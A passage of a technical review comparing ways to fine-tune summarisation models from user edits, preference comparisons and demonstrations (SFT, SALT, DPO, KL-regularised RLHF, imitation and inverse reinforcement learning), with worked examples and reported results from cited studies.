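$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_k \log \pi(y'_k \mid x, y'_{<k}) - \sum_{k \in K} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \sum_{k \in D} \log\big(1 - \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

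where $y_{<k}$ is the text before token *k*. The first two sums raise the probability of added and kept words, and the last lowers that of removed words. For "driving" the last term is −log(1 − 0.6), or 0.92. It approaches zero as the word becomes improbable, so there is no reward for pushing the probability down forever.

The third approach applies DPO, with the edited text as chosen and the draft as rejected. "First date" has the same probability in both texts, so it cancels out of the loss. The table shows how one training step would change the model's raw scores for the next word, before conversion to probabilities. At the start of training, the DPO figures also need a factor of β/2.

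| Loss | "cycling" | "driving" | All other words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edited text | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| SALT with equal weights | +1.1 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The losses differ more in how they treat the words after the correction. "To the beach" is right in both texts. SFT makes it more likely after "cycling", and SALT makes it more likely after either word. DPO makes it more likely after "cycling" but less likely after "driving". *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), a paper on clinical summaries, gives this as a reason DPO may not suit small edits, since it rewards and penalises many of the same tokens.

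DPO's loss also depends only on how much the chosen text's probability changes relative to the rejected text's. If "cycling" fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and "driving" from 0.6 to 0.1, the loss with β = 0.1 would improve from 0.69 to 0.64, although the model would now write some other word 80% of the time. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the general problem that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts can fall together, which shifts probability to texts unlike either.

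SALT has a different weakness, because it compares words rather than meanings. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a patient said he had no more chest pain, the draft read "chest pain", and the user corrected it to "Denies chest pain". Both words of the draft remain in the correction, so SALT rewards the model for opening with either "chest" or "Denies".

### Edited clinical notes

Yao and colleagues collected 215 notes that doctors and scribes had edited in their ordinary work, without instructions. Seventy of these supplied 1,279 training examples, each consisting of a passage of conversation, a draft and an edited summary. The team used these examples to further train a T5 model that had already been trained on the task with other conversations.

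SFT on the edits scored 57.77 in ROUGE-1 against new edited summaries, and SALT scored 58.39. SFT also lowered the model's score on its original task from 36.07 to 34.27. To prevent this, the team mixed in older examples and treated each reference summary as if it were an edit of the model's draft. With these "imitation edits", SALT scored 60.43 on the edited summaries and 36.26 on the original task, compared with 59.57 and 35.55 for plain SFT on both the edits and the older examples.

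Compared with the SFT model, the SALT model repeated about 5% fewer of the words that users had removed, but it also used about 7% fewer of the words they had added. Among medical terms alone, it used about 7% more of the added ones and only 1% fewer of the removed ones.

The team compared SALT with DPO on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.381 for SFT and 0.379 for DPO at its better setting. DPO did slightly better than SFT on some other overlap measures. All these scores measure closeness to the edited text, and for privacy reasons nobody outside the workflow rated the summaries of the edited notes. The results therefore support SALT for small models and small edits, but provide little evidence about large ones.

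Imitation edits can also replace human editing altogether. When the T5 model was trained further on references it had already seen, SFT lowered its score from 36.07 to 35.77, while SALT raised it slightly, to 36.16. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) instead uses ChatGPT to insert errors into good reference summaries, creating the rejected texts. This is cheap, but ChatGPT invents the errors, and they may not be the ones the summariser tends to make.

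### Corrections that shorten a summary

In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers look only for factual errors in 2,561 summaries that the PEGASUS model had written for XSum articles. The workers found errors in 71.1% of them. For each faulty summary, they explained the error, gave instructions for correcting it and made the smallest edit that would fix it.

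The edited summaries scored 0.90 on DAE, an automatic measure of how well the article supports the summary, compared with 0.69 for the drafts and 0.62 for XSum's own references. But editing lowered the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the references, from 48.0 to 40.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the drafts and references shared some errors, in which case ROUGE would penalise the corrections.

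The team used these edits, with 701 faulty summaries, to train models to edit a given draft rather than to write a new summary. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, raised the DAE score of test drafts from 0.704 to 0.835 without comments from the worker, and to 0.911 when it also received the worker's instructions and explanation.

Removing and replacing information were the most common repairs, and the edited summaries were shorter than the drafts. This matters for reward models because the 6.7-billion-parameter one in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 OpenAI study handled such edits poorly. Across all edits, however, it favoured the labellers' minimally improved summaries over the originals 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). A single word could affect its score, which rose by 0.64 when an editor changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in the summary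 of a post about a crush.

When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. For edits that lengthened the summary, an appendix with slightly different counts gives 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people. A policy trained on this reward would therefore be rewarded too little for removing unsupported details, although removing them is often the right fix. SFT on the edited text avoids this bias because the shorter version is the target.

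### Thorough and partial editors

People often fix what bothers them most and leave tolerable faults alone. SFT then imitates the remaining faults, and SALT rewards them because the editor kept those words. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters for three uses of the same data: SFT on the edited text, DPO on the pair, and reinforcement learning that penalises the amount of editing.

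The theory assumes that a user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the best possible response, and that other edits tend to improve the text. One round of editing then reduces the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times its original size. At most a tenth of the distance remains when γ = 0.9, but up to nine tenths may remain when γ = 0.1. SFT learns to reproduce texts that have been edited once, so more data of the same kind cannot remove this gap. DPO does not have this limit because it needs only the direction of improvement, but the drafts must cover the relevant range of responses. Learning from the amount of editing works best when that amount is easy to predict.

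The experiments covered SFT and DPO but left out the cost method, which was hard to implement. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and another language model edited them to suit hidden preferences about style. A thorough editor applied every preference and a partial one only a random selection. The team then measured how much a thorough editor changed the trained model's output on 200 new examples, relative to the output's length:

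| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| SFT | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |

On summaries, SFT did much better after training on thorough edits, as the theory predicts. DPO's lead after partial edits is less certain, because the SFT score varied by 0.19 between runs, and SFT came out slightly ahead when a different language model did the test editing (0.770 against 0.780, where lower is better). Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries with either test editor, plausibly because the SFT term keeps the edited text likely while the DPO term separates it from the draft. DPO and the combined loss both tended to repeat text endlessly,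 and the team cut off the repetition before scoring.

The tasks came from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), which used edits without any fine-tuning. The paper's system, CIPHER, asks a language model to describe the preference that would explain each edit, such as "bullet points". For a new document, it retrieves the descriptions inferred from similar documents and adds them to the prompt. Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Users can read and correct the descriptions, unlike a model's parameters.

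The simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and playful stories for news. When the system inferred one description of the user's preferences for all documents, its summaries needed more editing than with no learning. Fine-tuning on pooled edits carries a similar risk if the model has no way to distinguish edits made for different purposes. In a small check with seven people, CIPHER's summaries were preferred to those of the best rival method in 73.3% of 15 pairs. Neither study included accuracy among the preferences.

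### Edits that people make at work

Asking people to edit summaries to train a model is expensive. Liu and colleagues paid $1.20 to $2.00 per summary at a rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes each, including the explanation. Edits that people make for their own work need no separate labelling, but they still take the user's time, and people make them to finish a document rather than to teach a model.

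Airbnb uses such edits from customer-support staff. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, note that some edits reflect individual taste or the needs of one case. They therefore kept only pairs in which a language model and human reviewers judged the edit a clear improvement, and had a stronger model rewrite edits that failed a quality check. Further SFT and preference training on this data raised the overall score on 1,200 conversations from 0.879 to 0.885. The gain is statistically significant but small. Because some edits were rewritten, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the staff's own edits.

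A more serious problem is that editors often add facts that are missing from the model's input. The man who wrote the beach post might add his date's age to a summary, which the post never mentions. SFT would then teach the model to supply ages without any basis in the post, and SALT and DPO would reward the same addition. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 doctor-patient encounters for which an AI product had drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support, such as a recent laboratory result. They warn against SALT's assumption that every edit by a clinician is a good target.

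To address this, they split each revision into separate edits, classify them, and undo those that are unsupported or reflect personal style. Because the real notes are private, they tested this on 5,821 hospital stays from a public dataset, using GPT-5.5 to simulate the edits from clinician-written summaries. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 edits in a sample to be reasonable. SFT on the unfiltered edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but increased unsupported content. Filtering the edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase.

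A filter of this kind can undo a bad change, but it cannot supply a correction the editor never made. The edited text also covers the same points in the same order as the draft, unless the editor starts again.

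## How imitation and preference optimisation are related mathematically

Like SFT, RLHF with a KL penalty steers the model towards a particular distribution of summaries. SFT on samples from that distribution would have the same optimum.

### One target for two methods

For a document *x*, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

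Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually one trained by SFT. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator does not yet add up to one over all summaries. Dividing it by its sum, *Z*(*x*), turns it into a distribution, and the objective splits into two terms:

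$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. π\* is the starting distribution with each summary's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the starting model writes only three summaries of the beach post, and β = 1:

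| Summary | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × $e^{r}$ | Probability under π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

A model that always wrote summary C would have an average reward of 2, compared with 1.35 for π\*. But its penalty would be 1.61 instead of 0.32, so its total would be 0.39, which is lower than the starting model's 0.70. The highest possible total is 1.03, which π\* achieves. With β = 10, the optimal probabilities are 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to their starting values. With β = 0.1, the probability of summary C is more than 99.99%.

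SFT on samples from π\* has the same target, because its average loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training texts. One way to get these samples is to draw drafts from the starting model and keep each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward. Out of 1,000 drafts, this filter would keep about 68 of the 500 copies of A, 110 of the 300 copies of B and all 200 copies of C. The 378 kept drafts have the proportions in the last column of the table.

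The methods therefore differ in where their samples come from. SFT needs texts from the target distribution, whereas RLHF scores texts from the current model. If the starting model writes an excellent summary once in a million attempts, the filter may have to discard almost a million drafts to keep one. RLHF can get there gradually, because its samples improve during training. (ILF's derivation begins with a similar exponential target but leaves out the starting probabilities.)

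### When the model cannot match the target

SFT on samples from π\* minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π\* ‖ π), while RLHF minimises the reverse, KL(π ‖ π\*). Both are zero when π = π\*, but they penalise different errors. The forward divergence is large when the model almost never writes summaries that are common under the target. The reverse divergence is large when the model often writes summaries that are very unlikely under the target, but it adds no penalty for a good summary that the model never writes.

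Suppose the target gives a probability of 0.49 to each of two summaries of the beach post, "I'm nervous about my date" and "He's nervous about his date". The muddled versions, "I'm nervous about his date" and "He's nervous about my date", get 0.01 each. Suppose also that the model is too simple to make the second pronoun depend on the first. Likelihood training fits the frequency of each pronoun separately, so all four sentences get a probability of 0.25 and half the summaries are muddled. Minimising the reverse divergence instead produces the same consistent version about 95% of the time and a muddled one just under 5% of the time. The other consistent version almost disappears, and where training starts determines which of the two dominates.

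Real language models handle pronouns easily, but the same trade-off may arise with anything they cannot represent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, calls the two behaviours mode covering and mode seeking. A mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the trade-off with eight toy models that predicted each token only from the one before, and so could not represent the target. With β = 0.02, reward training produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but with very little variety. The model with the lowest forward KL divergence was much closer to the target (0.95, compared with 5.86 for the reward-trained model), but only 43% of its outputs were valid. A summariser that failed this often would be of little use to readers, even if it had better coverage.

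The trade-off is smaller when the model can get close to the target. *TMPO* (2026), a study of diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the forward KL divergence is δ, the error in any output's probability is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The paper presents this as an advantage of forward KL, but the same bound holds for reverse KL. The choice of direction matters when the model cannot match the target exactly.

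Some of the loss of variety comes from the target itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the reward, the starting model and the strength of the penalty together determine the target's shape. With β = 0.1, the three-summary target is almost entirely summary C, so SFT on perfect samples from it would lose just as much variety. If two good summaries have the same reward but the starting model writes one a hundred times as often as the other, π\* preserves that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all the high-reward regions.

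Experiments find less variety after preference training, but they do not establish that the direction of the divergence is the cause. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews several studies in which reinforcement learning on preferences reduced diversity more than SFT did. Some of the loss is avoidable, since *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports TL;DR summaries that were 16.66% more diverse than those from ordinary RLHF for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 6.22% more diverse for a 7-billion-parameter one.

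*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that full post-training raised win rates on CNN/DM and XSum from 26–48% to 83–95% but reduced diversity. Models trained by reinforcement learning without SFT first kept more diversity, on average across 15 tasks, than the fully post-trained models. Mode seeking therefore cannot fully explain the loss of diversity, although the models without SFT were also much weaker on some tasks.

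### RLHF as a Bayesian update

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. To turn rewards into probabilities, they assume that no reward is above zero and define the probability that a summary counts as optimal as

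$$p(\text{optimal} \mid y) = e^{r(y)}$$

Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change π\*, so the three rewards in the example can become −2, −1 and 0. The probabilities of being optimal are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1, the same as the filter's acceptance rates. By Bayes' rule, an accepted summary is A, B or C with probability 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 respectively. RLHF's target is therefore this posterior distribution.

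Overall, the filter accepts a share of 0.378. For any policy, Korbak and colleagues show that

$$\log p(\text{optimal}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is RLHF's objective with β = 1. In the example, the left-hand side is log 0.378, or about −0.97. The right-hand side is −1.30 for the starting model and equals the left-hand side for π\*. Statisticians call this method variational inference. They approximate a posterior that is hard to sample from by adjusting a distribution that is easy to sample from. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the corresponding proof for any β.

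This view explains why the training objective includes a KL penalty. Without it, the best policy produces only the summary with the highest reward, even if the reward model is perfect. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who wants a single summary of a document. But they note that a model's probability distribution can indicate its uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

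The Bayesian view also distinguishes two kinds of failure. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward model misjudges summaries, or the trained model may approximate a good target badly. If the target is wrong, approximating it more closely can make the summaries worse.

Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds by matching a distribution rather than by maximising reward. They note that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL penalty, while Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises the forward divergence from a target distribution, gets results comparable to RLHF's. But training in practice may never reach the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues also accept that their account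 gives little guidance on choosing β and does not explain why reward in one set of experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Whether RLHF imitates preferred summaries

The Bayesian view takes the reward as given. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also derives the reward model's training from imitation, in four steps.

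1. Define a policy from the reward model by setting β = 1, so that $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$.
2. Fit this policy to the preferred summaries with the ordinary SFT loss. Apart from a constant, the loss for a preferred summary $y_w$ is

$$-r(x,y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

3. The sum covers every possible summary, so replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a distribution that gives half its probability to $y_w$ and half to the rejected summary $y_l$. The loss then becomes, again apart from a constant, the usual one for a reward model:

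$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

4. Train an ordinary language model to match $\pi_r$ by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which is the reinforcement learning step of RLHF.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of preferred outputs. In their account, training first fits the reward model to the preferred summaries using the forward KL divergence, then fits the policy to the reward model using the reverse KL divergence.

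The replacement in the third step is a weak point because a rejected summary has lost a comparison, so it is not a typical draft. The earlier example of a half-good model shows how much this matters. In that example, 61.5% of the chosen summaries are good, and good summaries have a reward about 0.99 higher than bad ones. With those rewards, RLHF produces 73% good summaries at β = 1 and would match the chosen summaries only at β ≈ 2.1.

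When summaries have only two levels of quality, some value of β always makes preference optimisation produce them in the same proportions as imitating preferred summaries, but with more levels usually no value does. Imitation multiplies a summary's starting probability by at most two, because labellers can prefer it at most 100% of the time and the average is 50%. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ used in preference optimisation has no such limit before normalisation.

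### What DIL changes

Xiao and colleagues' own method, DIL (direct imitation learning), starts from the reverse divergence between the model and the distribution of preferred summaries. Minimising that divergence is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1 and the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Nobody knows $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, but statisticians have ways to estimate the ratio of two distributions from samples. DIL uses a least-squares estimator and, like DPO, expresses the ratio through the model itself. With $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the loss is

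$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIL}} = -\rho(y_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(y_l)^2$$

The reward model's loss assumes that the chance of preferring one summary depends only on the difference between two scores (the Bradley–Terry model), but DIL doesn't. DIL's loss also depends on how likely each text is, not just on their relative probabilities. In the example of the corrected word, the probability of the correct word, "cycling", fell from 0.2 to 0.1, and that of the wrong word, "driving", fell from 0.6 to 0.1. DPO's loss improved, but DIL's gets slightly worse, rising from −0.500 to −0.486, because halving the probability of the correct word outweighs the benefit of suppressing the wrong one.

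The estimator requires samples from the starting model, but DIL uses rejected summaries instead. In the half-good example, this makes DIL's loss lowest when 73% of the summaries are good, the same as for RLHF with β = 1. Samples from the starting model would have given 61.5%. So DIL does not exactly imitate the preferred summaries either, though here the discrepancy raises the share of good ones. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues also departed from the derivation by averaging log-probabilities over tokens to avoid a bias from length.

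The TL;DR experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with GPT-4 as the judge. DIL's summaries beat those of the SFT model 75.5% of the time and the preferred summaries in the dataset 60.3% of the time. The figures for DPO were 71.2% and 57.6%. DIL's lead is three to four points, reported without margins of error. A model that sampled from exactly the distribution of preferred summaries would beat them only half the time, so 60.3% suggests that something besides imitation contributed, perhaps including sampling that favours likely outputs.

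### Why training through a reward model can win

SFT and RLHF often produce different results in practice, even if they can share an optimum. Xiao and colleagues argue that the two would coincide only with complete data and unlimited computation, and that without these the reverse divergence suits alignment better because it concentrates on good outputs.

RLHF with a separate reward model often beats DPO, although both learn from the same comparisons and aim for the same optimum. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two give the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, training finds the exact optimum, and the set of available policies includes it. Because the reward model learned from the same comparisons, its scores for new summaries contain no new human judgements, so training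 through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

To test this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR comparisons. The offline version applied DPO to the original pairs. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst as a new pair. Both versions used the same optimiser, settings and number of training steps, and the reward models started from the same SFT model. GPT-4o still preferred the online model's summaries. A round of online training also improved a model that DPO had already trained on the same human data.

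The team then examined several possible explanations.

- More samples might make the optimum easier to find. But adding posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the amount of online training data, barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But online training still improved on DPO when all the summaries came from a single SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners.
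- Online training might stay closer to the starting model. But both versions had the same form of penalty.
- Reward models might simply judge better. They did predict held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and they were better at best-of-N selection. This describes the difference without explaining where it comes from.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler to learn than writing one. Suppose labellers mainly want a summary of the beach post to mention that it is a first date. A judge can check the finished summary for that fact. A writer has to choose each word according to how good the possible continuations are. For the policy that is optimal under a reward with β = 1, the value of choosing token *a* after the partial summary *s* is

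$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, s, a)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

DPO has to learn the *Q* values indirectly for every token. A reward model only has to learn *r*, and reinforcement learning then computes the value of each token from it. In principle, one can convert *r* to *Q* and back, but getting *Q* from *r* is much harder than getting the policy from *Q*.

If a simple reward is also easier to learn from limited data, training a reward model first restricts the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is then equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation over this smaller set of policies, provided that the reinforcement learning step can reach its target exactly.

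Their account predicts that judging does not require a large model, and reward models much smaller than the summariser were almost as good at best-of-N selection as ones of the same size. It also predicts that the advantage of online training shrinks when writing is no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, the advantage fell to about one percentage point at most. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order as in the reference summary. A judge using that score would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew the reference could copy it, so writing would be no harder than judging. An extra pass of offline DPO still improved the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

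With ordinary summaries, the online lead stayed at 10 to 12 points as the team reduced the number of comparisons. Under their account, the lead would vanish with unlimited data, so the available data seem to be far from enough for this task.

A related theoretical result concerns learning from experts who do the same task in different ways, as people who write summaries do. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, summarises it as showing that the shortfall can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples with a learned judge, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number with imitation. Halving the shortfall would then take twice the data with a judge, compared with four times the data with imitation.

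### Objections to the judging account

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this account. It proves that a model trained with DPO's loss can learn to score correct answers above wrong ones without learning to write them, because its implicit reward depends on how much the probability of an answer has changed. If correct answers start with a total probability of one in a million, raising it to about seven in a million can be enough to score every correct answer two points above every wrong one when β = 1.

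They demonstrated this with a classic puzzle, finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard in general. A one-billion-parameter model could not produce a single correct route, yet its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate when used to judge new routes, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

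Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit reward models judge less accurately because they rely on particular words. They trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When they paraphrased the answers, ordinary reward models remained perfectly accurate, but the accuracy of implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance. Training had made the implicit models more likely to produce the original wording, but had not taught them to favour other ways of agreeing. In tests with real chat data, implicit reward models also did worse than ordinary ones on paraphrases and translations, but matched or beat them on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

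This undermines reward accuracy as evidence that DPO struggles because writing is hard. It doesn't rule out the broader account, because a model can judge summaries well and still write them badly, and reinforcement learning may help turn its judgement into better writing. But reliance on particular words could also explain Swamy and colleagues' two special cases. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a model that learned only from wording would lose little in either test. Varying the wording and the difficulty of writing separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

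The advantage may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to check code and found that the gap between offline DPO and online reinforcement learning fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion.

### When "RLHF is imitation" is true

For a fixed reward and a positive β, RLHF with a KL penalty always aims for the distribution π\*. It gives the same result as SFT on samples from π\* under these conditions:

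- the model can represent π\* exactly;
- the SFT data are samples from π\*, with enough of them to determine the whole distribution;
- both methods reach their optimum instead of stopping early or settling on a worse solution.

The claim that RLHF imitates the summaries people preferred needs a further condition. For every summary that the starting model can write,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

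where *c*(*x*) may be any number that depends only on the document. Substituting this reward into the formula for π\* gives exactly $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons does not generally meet this condition, and with a small β, RLHF aims for a distribution much more concentrated on high-reward summaries than the one people's choices produced.

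## Inferring what people want from the summaries they write

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between summaries. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward using only summaries that people wrote, by looking for a reward that scores them above the summariser's own. The summariser then trains on that reward, as in RLHF.

### From a demonstration to a reward

With a KL penalty, every reward *r* has an optimal policy $\pi_r$, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely. For a demonstration *y\**, they maximise

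$$\log \pi_r(y^* \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y^*)}{\beta} - \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Xiao and colleagues' derivation of RLHF uses the same expression, with preferred summaries in place of demonstrations. If θ stands for the reward model's parameters, the direction of steepest increase is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_r(y^* \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\theta r(x,y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

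Training therefore raises the score of the human summary and lowers the scores of summaries that the model would write under the current reward.

Suppose authors write summaries A, B and C of the beach post with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, while the starting model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β = 1 and each summary has its own reward, starting at zero, the average gradient for each reward is the authors' probability minus the model's, which gives −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. Adding these to the rewards raises the optimal policy's probability of C from 0.2 to 0.32. Training stops when the policy's probabilities match the authors'.

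IRL uses on-policy data to estimate the second term in the gradient. This term comes from a sum over every possible summary, which is too large to compute, so IRL estimates it with samples from the model. SFT doesn't need these samples because a language model normalises its probabilities one token at a time, over a vocabulary small enough to sum exactly. IRL's samples also include awkward openings that no author wrote, so the reward model can learn to give them low scores.

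Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that text is well suited to this approach because each action has the predictable effect of adding one token to the text. A robot would need a simulator or real-world trials to find out the effects of its actions.

### The training loop

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, alternate between training a reward model and training the summariser.

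1. SFT on the demonstrations produces a starting model.
2. The current model writes its own summaries of the documents that have demonstrations.
3. A reward model trains on pairs in which the demonstration counts as preferred and the model's summary as rejected.
4. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the summariser on the new reward, and the process returns to step 2.

Step 3 uses the standard reward model loss, although nobody has compared the summaries. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, that loss is lowest when

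$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) depends only on the document. A summary earns a high score if people are more likely to write it than the model is.

Sun arrives at the same ratio from a different starting point. Minimising the reverse KL divergence instead of SFT's forward one requires knowing how much likelier the authors are than the model to write a given summary. A classifier trained to distinguish the two sources can estimate this. If *D* is its probability that a text is human, then at its optimum log(*D*/(1 − *D*)) equals the log ratio above, and the model should maximise it. (Sun's formula for this update has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since it would push the model away from the demonstrations.)

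Sun suggests SFT for tasks with a narrow range of right answers, and classifier-based training for open-ended tasks, especially when there are few demonstrations. Sun calls the paper preliminary, argues for this on theoretical grounds and cites earlier work outside language modelling.

### A version that needs no samples

IRL doesn't always require on-policy data. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rework an existing method, IQLearn, so that it trains on the demonstrations alone. Their loss adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

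$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \Big[-\log \pi(y^*_k \mid x, y^*_{<k}) + \lambda\big(V_k + \log \pi(y^*_k \mid x, y^*_{<k}) - \gamma V_{k+1}\big)^2\Big]$$

$V_k$ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated raw scores for every possible token at position *k*, and γ is a discount factor. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ordinary SFT. Adding the same number to every raw score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so SFT does not constrain $V_k$. The penalty links each $V_k$ to the next one, which lets later tokens influence how the model learns earlier ones.

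An IQLearn update took 196 milliseconds on the smallest T5 model tested, compared with 189 for SFT. Generating a batch of samples would have added 443 milliseconds. On XSum, IQLearn produced slightly higher ROUGE scores than SFT and more varied summaries. On TL;DR, a small PaLM 2 model trained with IQLearn also scored higher than one trained with SFT at low temperatures. With only a small part of XSum as training data, SFT began to overfit and its scores fell, but IQLearn's scores did not.

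Adding the model's own samples made answers to mathematics problems more varied but barely more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model cannot delete a token it has written. In a toy navigation task, training an agent on its own attempts raised its success rate by over 11% when it could undo a wrong move, but helped much less when it could not. On-policy training may therefore correct drift less in text than in robotics.

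### Demonstrations as automatic winners

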